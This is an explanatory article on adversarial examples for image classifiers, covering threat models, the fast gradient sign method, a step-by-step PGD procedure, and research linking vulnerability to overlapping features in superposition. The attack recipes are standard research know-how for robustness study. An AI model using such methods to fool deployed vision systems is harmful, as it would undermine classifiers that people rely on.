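# Adversarial images designed to exploit learned feature interactions in image classifiers

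## What is an adversarial image, and what does it exploit?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "ostrich" or "washer". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An adversarial example is an input built to make such a model give a wrong answer where a person would still give the right one. In the best-known cases, an attacker shifts each pixel's brightness by a few steps out of 255. The picture looks unchanged, but a network that labelled the original correctly now gives a different label, often with high confidence.

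Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The problem is still open, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that neural networks remain nowhere near as robust as human vision. In their experiments, a standard network classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% when an attack could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps.

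Random changes of the same size do very little damage. The attacker's advantage comes from knowing or estimating how the trained network combines its inputs into a decision.

### From pixels to a label

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the usual source of realistic test images. Networks commonly take its pictures at 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers per picture. A convolutional network first slides small filters over this grid. Each filter is a patch of weights, perhaps 3 × 3 pixels in size. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them, adds up the products and typically replaces a negative sum with zero. One filter may respond to vertical edges, another to green next to brown. Later layers apply their own filters to the outputs of earlier ones, combining edges into textures and textures into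 object parts such as ears or wheels. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, from an edge to an ear.

The last step is plain arithmetic. By then the network has condensed the picture into a short list of numbers, $h(x)$; for ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, the list has 512 entries. Each class $c$ has its own weight vector $w_c$, and the class's score, or logit, is a dot product, written here as in Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*:

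$$z_c = w_c^{\top} h(x)$$

The classifier labels an image with the class that has the highest logit, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the decision boundary between two classes as the set of images for which their logits are equal. An attack has to move the image across such a boundary.

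An attacker can find a way across the decision boundary using the same method that trains the network. Training uses the gradient of a loss $J(x, y)$, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$, to determine how to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image $x$ instead. One backward pass through the network gives all 150,528 entries of this gradient, one per pixel value. The sign of each entry shows whether brightening or darkening that value raises the loss, and its size shows how fast.

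The gradient also has a useful structure. Suppose the attacker wants class $k$ to overtake the correct class $y$. Because the logits are dot products, the gradient of the gap between them splits into one term per entry of $h$:

$$\nabla_x (z_k - z_y) = \sum_j (w_{k,j} - w_{y,j})\, \nabla_x h_j(x)$$

Each term takes the pixel changes that would raise one entry of $h$ and weights them by how much more that entry counts towards the wrong class than the right one. A good perturbation therefore raises many entries of $h$ and lowers many others at the same time, in the proportions in which the last layer adds them.

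### Budgets and threat models

"Looks unchanged" is too vague to test, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon): the largest change an attacker may make to an image, measured by a stated norm. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to the pixel values. Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

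An l-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can change all of them. An l2 limit caps the total length of the change, however it is distributed. A common l-infinity limit is 8/255, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Changing every value by that amount in an image with 150,528 values gives an l2 length of about 12.2. An l2 limit of 12.2 would allow that same change, but it would also allow an attacker to switch about 148 values from fully dark to fully bright and leave the rest alone. Because the two limits allow quite different images, a robustness figure means little unless the norm is also given.

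Even when the size of the change is limited, definitions of a successful attack vary. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out three. An attack may count as successful if the model's answer changes, if the answer is wrong for the new image, or if the answer differs from the true label of the original image. These nearly coincide when the model is accurate and the change is tiny, because the true label stays the same. They diverge when the attacker may add something large and visible, because the true label may then change and someone has to check that people still see the original class. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) counts an image as adversarial only if the model classified the unaltered version correctly, which keeps ordinary mistakes from counting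 as successful attacks.

The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. The attacker's goal may be any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one chosen wrong class (a targeted attack). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran both kinds on the same photographs at several resolutions and found that targeted attacks required only modestly more change to the image, with a smaller difference at higher resolutions.

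A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but can query the model and observe its outputs. The attacker can also train or download a substitute model, create an adversarial image that fools it, and submit that image to the real target. This second method relies on transfer, which is when an attack built on one model also works on another.

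The usual summary of a model's resistance is its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Salvatore and colleagues point out that any measured value is an upper bound. In principle, an image is robustly classified only if no change within the budget alters its label. Nobody can test every such change, so a stronger attack may succeed where the tested ones failed.

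### The early attacks, 2013 to 2017

Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$, measured by the l2 norm, that makes the network assign $l$ to $x + r$ while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. They could not solve this exactly, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for label $l$. On AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, they turned randomly chosen photographs into images that the network labelled "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

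They also found that adversarial images transferred between small non-convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Images built against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with layers of 100 units. Gaussian noise 50% larger than the adversarial changes caused no errors.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step. Near the original image the loss behaves roughly like a linear function, $J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the largest increase comes from moving every value by exactly ε in the direction of its gradient entry. This is the fast gradient sign method:

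$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient $g$ of the loss, keeps only the signs, multiplies them by ε and adds the result to the image. Under an l2 budget, the best single step is instead $\varepsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$, which is the gradient rescaled to the permitted length. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) includes this variant.

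With ε = 0.1, Goodfellow and colleagues got an 87.15% error rate from a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their preprocessing gave the pixel values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so this ε is not in the same units as a limit of 8/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

A single gradient step works well only if the linear approximation behind it is accurate. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) therefore took many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the image to keep the change within the allowed limit. They also gave a targeted version, which lowers the loss for a chosen class instead of raising it for the correct one. They targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, so that a successful attack would cause a large error, such as mistaking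 a dog for an aeroplane, rather than a confusion between two breeds of sled dog.

They tested these attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3, a convolutional network. The single-step method halved the accuracy of the network's top guess even at the smallest limit on pixel changes, 2 brightness steps out of 255. The targeted iterative method made the network misclassify most images at fairly small limits. In a separate experiment, they printed attacked images and photographed the pages with a phone, and the network still misclassified a large fraction of them.

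The version now in general use is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a standard test:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which maps any image outside the budget to the nearest image within it. For an l-infinity budget, the procedure is as follows.

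1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip any value that now lies more than ε from its original, and keep every value within the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 10 to 50 times, then restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

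A search of this kind could easily get stuck at a low peak, since the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different peaks of nearly the same height, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence is limited to the networks they tried, and a defence that spoils the gradients can still make PGD fail while the model remains vulnerable.

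### Why design beats chance

The advantage of a designed change over a random one is easiest to see in a model with no layers. One example is a linear score, $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$, over $n$ = 150,528 inputs, where every weight has the same size $m$ and some are positive and some negative. The attacker may change each input by ε.

If each change matches the sign of its weight, every product $w_i \delta_i$ equals $+\varepsilon m$, and the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$. If a coin toss decides each sign, the products are $+\varepsilon m$ or $-\varepsilon m$ at random and largely cancel. Their sum averages zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The ratio between the two is

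$$\frac{\varepsilon m n}{\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n} = \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$$

The aligned change and the random pattern have the same l-infinity size and l2 length, so neither is easier to see by those measures. If the image is far enough from the boundary that an aligned change needs a tenth of its budget to cross it, a random pattern at full budget would cross only if its effect were almost 39 standard deviations from its average, which will never happen in practice.

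Equal weights are the most favourable case for the attacker. The ratio is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by their l2 length. It is about 310 for weights drawn from a bell curve, and much lower if a few inputs have most of the total weight. In outline, this is Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many tiny changes add up to one large change in the output.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved the square-root rule for linear classifiers. Deep networks are not linear, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the rule to curved decision boundaries, provided the curvature is small. It also covered an intermediate case, in which the attacker picks the best change within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions out of $d$. That change has to be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times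 as long as the smallest one that works in the full space.

Average measurements on three types of convolutional network, including two trained on ImageNet, were within 10% of this prediction for subspaces with as few as a hundredth of the dimensions. An attacker limited to a subspace that small needs a change only about ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible. For pure noise, where the change follows a single random direction, the paper has the theorem and an example image but no comparable table.

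Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare adversarial and random perturbations directly in *PRBench*. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, attacked them with PGD, and separately drew 100 random perturbations per test image, shifting each pixel value by a uniform random amount up to a given radius. The table shows two of their models after ordinary training. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, and DeiT-Tiny is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

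| Measure | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Tiny (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 94.85% | 95.92% |
| Accuracy under 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct predictions surviving noise of radius 8/255 | 97.64% | 98.23% |
| The same, radius 0.08 | 76.19% | 87.39% |
| The same, radius 0.12 | 47.07% | 73.17% |

The noise figures count only images that the model originally classified correctly, while the PGD figures count all test images, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much. Uniform noise also has a typical shift of only about 58% of its radius, whereas PGD can shift every value by the full radius. Even so, the noise of radius 0.12 in the last row has a typical shift of 0.069, more than twice the largest shift that a budget of 8/255 allows, and the convolutional network still kept nearly half of its correct answers.

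An image can be close to a classifier's decision boundary in many directions. Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would seldom hit. Paiton and colleagues later took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions per image in which the boundary was close. In normally trained networks, the changes needed to cross it stayed hard to see in all 50 directions, and the boundary mostly remained close in the directions between them too. Random noise is still an inefficient way to cross the boundary, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions and a random change has only about an eighth of its length in the space spanned by any given 50 directions.

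The linear account is only approximate. Most convolutional networks are piecewise linear, meaning they act as one linear function in a small region around an image and as another in the next region. If the linear account were exact, an image and its gradient-sign counterpart would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they do not, and that the gradient-sign direction crosses more region borders than a random direction does. The success of iterative attacks is consistent with this, because in a linear model the gradient would be the same everywhere and further steps would gain nothing. Linearity explains why small coordinated changes add up, but not why a trained network has its particular weak directions.

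Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to a range of resolutions and found that the larger versions were consistently easier to attack, which is consistent with the square-root rule. Their data violated the assumptions behind most proofs that high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable, because real image classes occupy far smaller regions than those proofs require. They leave open whether larger images are easier to attack because of geometry and the data or because of the networks' architecture.

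### A perturbation that looks like noise

In the classic small perturbation, a gradient computation determines the sign of each pixel's change, for a specific network and usually for a single image. The perturbation is therefore not random, though it looks like television static when magnified for display and people often describe such attacks as "adding noise".

In the linear example, flipping a random tenth of the signs still leaves 80% of the effect on average. Flipping a random half leaves only the small drift of ordinary noise, although the picture would look much the same. This tolerance for a few wrong signs may partly explain why some of Kurakin and colleagues' images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone.

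On MNIST, a network trained by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 89.4% of gradient-sign images. Training it on images with random noise of the same maximum size barely changed the error rate, which was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked images with their correct labels, reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

### Three meanings of "feature interaction"

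Researchers use the phrase "feature interaction" for three different things that an attack can exploit.

- **Overlapping directions:** a layer may represent more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, so that activating one feature partly activates others.
- **Joint effects of pixels:** changing two pixels or patches together can shift a logit by more or less than the sum of their separate effects, and the size of this surplus can depend on how many other pixels are present, which is the interaction order.
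- **Combinations of visible objects:** a network may give the wrong label to a scene because of two things that anyone can recognise in it, as in a copy/paste attack, where the attacker inserts one natural image into another.

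## How can an attack use features that overlap inside a network?

A layer's activations are a list of $m$ numbers, and such a list is a point in an $m$-dimensional space. Many researchers describe features as directions in that space. A feature direction is a vector $v_i$ that stands for one feature, such as pointed ears. The activations are then roughly the sum of all the feature directions, each scaled by the strength $a_i$ of its feature in the picture:

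$$h \approx \sum_i a_i v_i$$

An $m$-dimensional space has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more than $m$ features in that space, some of their directions must overlap, meaning that their dot products are not zero. This is called superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also require that some decoder can recover each feature's value from the activations to a stated accuracy. Without this requirement, a layer that merely scrambled its features would qualify. They distinguish superposition from a common symptom, neurons that respond to several unrelated things, because rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes also produces such neurons, without any overlap.

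A later layer can read feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the activations with $v_i$. If all feature directions have length 1, the result is

$$v_i^{\top} h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i^{\top} v_j)\, a_j$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference, the false activation that other features cause in this one because their directions overlap. For example, if "pointed ears" has an overlap of 0.2 with "wire mesh", a photograph of a fence that activates the mesh feature at strength 1 gives a reading of 0.2 for ears, even though it contains no animal.

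Interference does little harm on ordinary pictures because features are sparse, meaning most are absent from most pictures, so most terms in the sum are zero. A network can remove small leftovers by subtracting a threshold and applying the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two sparse features share a single dimension. A ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. High-dimensional spaces also have room for many nearly perpendicular directions, since the number that fit under a fixed small limit on overlap grows exponentially with the dimension.

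This depends on interference between features being rare and mostly small. But an attacker who chooses the input can make many small interference terms occur together with the same sign, so they add up.

### The toy model of Elhage and colleagues

The account of superposition in current use comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who showed it happening in small networks trained on artificial data. Each input is a list of $n$ feature values. A value is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to $m$ numbers and tries to rebuild it with the same weights:

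$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when the features were usually active, and it gave them perpendicular directions. When the features were equally important and sparse, each active only 5% of the time, the network stored all five in directions that formed a regular pentagon.

Interference is easy to calculate in the pentagon, where the five feature directions, numbered 0 to 4, each have length 1 and neighbours are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 0 is active, at strength 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, -0.81, -0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting a threshold of 0.31 and setting negative values to zero leaves only feature 0. But if features 0 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readout for feature 1, which lies between them, is 0.62. Subtracting the threshold leaves 0.31, so feature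 1 appears in the output even though it is absent from the input.

Elhage and colleagues saw a link between superposition and adversarial examples. Without superposition, the network's combined weights for rebuilding feature 0 are $(1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$, and no other input affects the result. With superposition, they look more like $(1, \eta, -\eta, \eta, \dots)$ for some small number $\eta$, so an attacker can alter the result by changing all the other inputs slightly, each with the sign that matches its weight. These many small effects add up, which is also what makes a linear classifier vulnerable.

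"Toy Models of Superposition" tested whether superposition makes a model more vulnerable to attack, allowing l2 changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Searching by gradient worked poorly because, on very sparse inputs, the ReLU units were at zero 99% of the time and gave no gradient, so the researchers used the weights to calculate the best attack on each feature and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but removing it entirely required training on attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. The researchers were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

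### The best perturbation for a classifier with a bottleneck

The toy model reconstructs its input and has no classes. Stevinson and colleagues extended the idea to classification in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (ICML 2026). Their basic network is linear. An encoder matrix $W_e$ compresses the input $x$ into $m$ numbers, $h = W_e x$, and the class vectors $w_c$ turn these into logits, $z_c = w_c^{\top} h$. The columns of $W_e$ are the feature directions $v_i$, one for each entry of $x$.

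Suppose that the correct class is $y$ and the attacker wants class $t$ to overtake it. A change $\delta$ to the input moves the activations by $W_e \delta$, so the gap between the two logits changes by

$$(w_t - w_y)^{\top} W_e\, \delta = g^{\top} \delta, \qquad g = W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_y)$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this dot product is at most $\|g\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, and it reaches that value only when $\delta$ points the same way as $g$. Under an l2 budget of ε, the best perturbation is therefore

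$$\delta^{*} = \varepsilon\, \frac{W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_y)}{\|W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_y)\|_2}$$

The difference $w_t - w_y$ is the direction inside the layer that favours the target over the correct class, and the transposed encoder converts it into changes to the input. Input $i$ changes in proportion to $v_i^{\top}(w_t - w_y)$. In the trained networks, the class vectors lined up with the feature directions of their own classes, so the change to each input depends on how much more its feature overlaps with the target class than with the correct one. An input that belongs to neither class still changes if its direction overlaps more with one than the other.

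This is the single gradient step for an l2 budget, and it is exact here because the network is linear. The formula holds for any linear classifier, with or without overlap, and Shi and colleagues point out that it does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Superposition makes the attack change unrelated inputs as well. If the feature directions were perpendicular, the entries of $g$ for those inputs would all be zero.

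### A worked example with five features

The pentagon can serve as a classifier with five inputs and five classes. The true class is the index of the largest input, and the class vectors equal the feature directions. The attacker starts from the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which belongs to class 0, and aims for class 1.

| Input | Overlap with class 1 | Overlap with class 0 | Difference (direction of change) | Value when the logits tie |
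|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 1.00 | -0.69 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.31 | -0.81 | 1.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | -0.81 | -0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | -0.81 | 0.31 | -1.12 | -0.22 |

The attack makes its largest changes to inputs 2 and 4, which belong to neither class. Input 2 lies next to class 1 and far from class 0, so raising it favours class 1. Input 4 lies next to class 0 and far from class 1, so lowering it also favours class 1.

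At the start, class 0 has a logit of 1 and class 1 has a logit of 0.31, a gap of 0.69. The vector of differences has length 1.86, so each unit of movement along it closes the gap by 1.86, and a change of length 0.69 / 1.86, or about 0.37, produces a tie. With any larger change in this direction, the network outputs class 1, although input 0 is still by far the largest at 0.86. A random change of the same length would typically shift the gap by less than half as much, and would be as likely to widen it as to narrow it.

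If the network has five dimensions and perpendicular feature directions, the best change lowers input 0 and raises input 1 by the same amount, leaving the other inputs unchanged. A change of length 0.71 brings the network to a tie, at the input (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). The true label is also tied there, so a further step changes the correct answer along with the network's answer, and the network makes no error.

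An attacker who changed only inputs 0 and 1 in the pentagon network would also need a change of length 0.71, and would end at the same tie, where the two inputs are actually equal. The entire reduction in length comes from changing the two unrelated inputs.

The example ignores the restriction that inputs should stay between 0 and 1. Input 4 starts at 0, so the attacker cannot lower it. If the attacker leaves it alone and changes the other inputs in the same proportions as before, the attack still works but needs a larger change, with a length of about 0.47 to reach a tie. Input 0 is still the largest input, at 0.78.

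The calculation extends to $k$ feature directions of length 1 that fan out evenly over $m$ dimensions. From an input with a single active feature, the length needed for a tie is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-c)\,m}{2k}}$$

where $c$ is the overlap between the two classes' directions. More features per dimension means a shorter attack, in line with what Elhage and colleagues measured.

### Tests on a synthetic task

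Stevinson and colleagues trained such networks on a task in which each class is assigned a group of inputs and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The true class after an attack can therefore be calculated by comparing the sums. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the true class.

They first compared the perturbations that PGD, the standard iterative gradient attack, found with the ones the formula predicts. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations of the same length scored zero.

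Close agreement is expected when a gradient attack is used on a linear network, so those figures mostly confirm that PGD works. Two variations are more informative. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the output made the network nonlinear, but the similarity was still 0.96 for 30 classes and 0.92 for 90. Attacks without access to gradients also tended towards the predicted direction. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from small trial changes, scored 0.86 for 30 classes and 0.79 for 90. Square Attack, a random search guided by the network's output scores, scored 0.55 for 90 classes.

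The next tests removed the overlap. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned perpendicular directions, and none of the 1,000 attacks tried at each budget succeeded. In another run, the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest while the others overlapped. Attacks between two overlapping classes did not change the inputs of the perpendicular class, as the formula predicts.

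They also varied the amount of compression. The table gives robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.2.

| Width of the bottleneck | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More compression made the networks steadily easier to attack. Whenever there was compression, the five-dimensional networks were more robust at the same ratio. One likely reason is that neighbouring directions can be further apart in more dimensions, which lowers $c$ in the formula above. With one class per dimension, and so no compression, no attack succeeded, but robust accuracy was still below 100%. This is presumably because inputs that the network misclassified before any attack, and attacks that change the true class, also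 count as errors.

I would be careful with the zero in 1,000.

The task has an exact rule, and a network with perpendicular feature directions can follow it perfectly. Any change in that network's answer is correct, so overlap is the only source of error in this task. An image classifier has no such exact rule to learn, and removing overlap from it could leave many other mistakes for an attacker to use.

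An attack depends on the directions that represent the classes as well as on the number of dimensions. Suppose a network represents three classes in a plane, with class 1 pointing right, class 2 pointing up and class 3 pointing diagonally between them. An attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the inputs of class 3, because class 3 overlaps equally with both. If class 3 instead points down and to the right, the attack changes its inputs more than those of either other class, even though both networks use the same plane.

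### Why an attack might transfer

Superposition offers one explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. The best perturbation depends only on dot products between directions. If one network's feature directions and class vectors are a rotated copy of another's, those dot products are equal, and the same perturbation is optimal for both. Attackers can also improve transfer in practice, for example by targeting a substitute model's internal layers.

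Two networks trained from different random starting points may arrange their features differently. Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the data make these arrangements more alike. They trained networks on three versions of the synthetic task. In the first, features were active independently. In the second, the features of paired classes became active together. In the third, the classes formed a cycle, and neighbours on the cycle were often active at the same time. For six classes in two dimensions, the average similarity between the arrangements in separately trained networks was 0.18 in the first version, 0.47 in the second and 0.92 in the third.

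Transfer rose in the same order, from 5% to 33% to 98%. The order also held in an earlier version of the paper, which used seven classes in two dimensions, but the rates were 18%, 32% and 94%. Changing the correlations also changes the task, so the transfer rates alone can't separate the effect of geometry from the effect of the task. The rotation argument strengthens the case for geometry by giving a reason why matching arrangements should share attacks.

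In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied correlations in more realistic data by compressing records of which words occur in passages of internet text. Related words formed clusters, and some features formed cycles. Interference between correlated features can be useful, because a feature that often accompanies another can add to the evidence for it. The usual account treats interference as noise for the network to filter out.

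### Image classifiers with a built-in bottleneck

Nobody can check the formula on photographs one input at a time, because a single pixel does not belong to a class. Stevinson and colleagues therefore built the overlap into the end of ordinary image classifiers. One linear layer compresses the network's final activations into $m$ numbers, and a second computes the logits from them. On CIFAR-10, setting $m = 2$ forces all ten class vectors into a plane, while $m = 10$ leaves room for each to be perpendicular to the rest.

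Each attack has two profiles, which cover every class except the source and target. One comes from the geometry of the class vectors in the bottleneck, and the other from the change to the image. A high correlation between them means that the overlaps predict how the attack involves the remaining classes. The table shows results for a vision transformer and for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The attacks on the transformer had an l-infinity budget of 2/255, and the corrupted images had ordinary damage such as blur, noise and simulated weather.

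| Bottleneck dimensions | Transformer: clean accuracy | Transformer: accuracy under PGD | Transformer: accuracy on corrupted images | Transformer: profile correlation | ResNet-50: clean accuracy | ResNet-50: profile correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% | 0.89 | 94.5% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% | 0.81 | 96.6% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% | 0.59 | 96.3% | 0.46 |
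| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 0.16 | 97.2% | 0.33 |

In the transformer, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.16 as the bottleneck widened. It fell less at a budget of 8/255, from 0.78 to 0.30. It also fell less on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 0.61 to 0.34 at the smaller budget.

The strongest transformer result comes from a poor classifier, since the two-dimensional bottleneck cut clean accuracy to 57.6%. The ResNet-50 replication in the paper's appendix largely addresses that concern. Its correlation fell in the same way, and the version with the tightest bottleneck still classified 94.5% of clean images correctly. The correlation also fell, from 0.70 to 0.15, in MLP-Mixer, an image classifier with neither convolutions nor attention.

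Stevinson and colleagues use the accuracy columns to argue against the simpler explanation that a tight bottleneck just makes a network weaker and more fragile. Accuracy on corrupted images rose and fell with clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack stayed low throughout, which suggests that attacks exploit something other than general weakness. This also limits how much the bottleneck can explain, since widening it from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. The extra room made attacks harder to predict from the overlaps between class vectors, but barely less successful. Features in earlier layers may still have overlapped, which the experiment did not control for.

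The similarity between models' geometry also depended on their making similar mistakes. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 tended to place easily confused classes, such as cats and dogs, close together. When training started from a transformer already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100%, the class vectors were about equally spaced, and their order varied at random between runs. Similar arrangements are therefore a less convincing explanation of why attacks transfer between very accurate classifiers, at least for the final layer.

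### From engineered bottlenecks to ordinary networks

Few practical classifiers have to represent ten classes in two dimensions, so Stevinson and colleagues also trained networks without an imposed bottleneck. Superposition still emerged under weight decay, a routine training penalty that keeps weights small. Prieto and colleagues also found the clustered arrangements more often in models trained with weight decay. These findings make overlap plausible in ordinary networks, but they do not show how much of the networks' vulnerability comes from overlap.

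The paper claims that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability in the settings studied, not that it is necessary. The earlier version included an example of a network that was vulnerable without superposition. This small network had learned to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, using sine and cosine features in perpendicular directions. PGD fooled it by disturbing the frequencies its calculation relied on. Knowing those frequencies, the researchers could build an attack by hand, without gradients. Its perturbation had a length of 0.22, compared with 0.17 for PGD. None of the attacks transferred to networks that had learned different frequencies.

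The features in a large network have no labels, and finding them is itself a research problem. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split a layer's activations into many features, few of them active at once. In a preliminary experiment, Stevinson and colleagues used autoencoders to split the 768-dimensional activations of a vision transformer into 49,152 features. They attacked images that the transformer had classified correctly until it misclassified all of them, whereas it still classified 98% correctly when they added random noise instead. When they replaced the activations at an early or middle layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the transformer classified only 1% to 2% of the attacked images correctly, so the reconstruction had kept most of what made the attack work. The experiment did not show which overlaps, if any, the attack had used.

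Researchers disagree about how common superposition is in trained networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that it was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that had supplied some of the best-known examples. With ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron in a language model contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neither result rules out overlapping directions, because neurons can be easy to interpret even when features are not perpendicular. But both weaken one of the usual reasons for assuming that superposition is everywhere.

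The mechanism may also matter less for some attacks than for others. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can change only a small patch of the image, or who must use the same perturbation on every image, may be unable to activate the right combination of features. Researchers disagree about whether superposition explains attacks that use small perturbations. Gorton and Lewis argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that it may be the main cause, while Bereska and colleagues report measurements in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) that contradict the simple form of that hypothesis.

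## Is feature overlap the cause of adversarial vulnerability?

Stevinson and colleagues showed that overlapping feature directions can make a network vulnerable. The evidence so far does not settle whether overlap explains the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers. An older explanation attributes it to the training data. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and training only for accuracy encourages a classifier to use them, even if an attacker can easily alter them.

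### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. This is broader than a feature direction, because the pattern exists in the data whether or not a network represents it. With two classes, labelled $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change that the budget allows:

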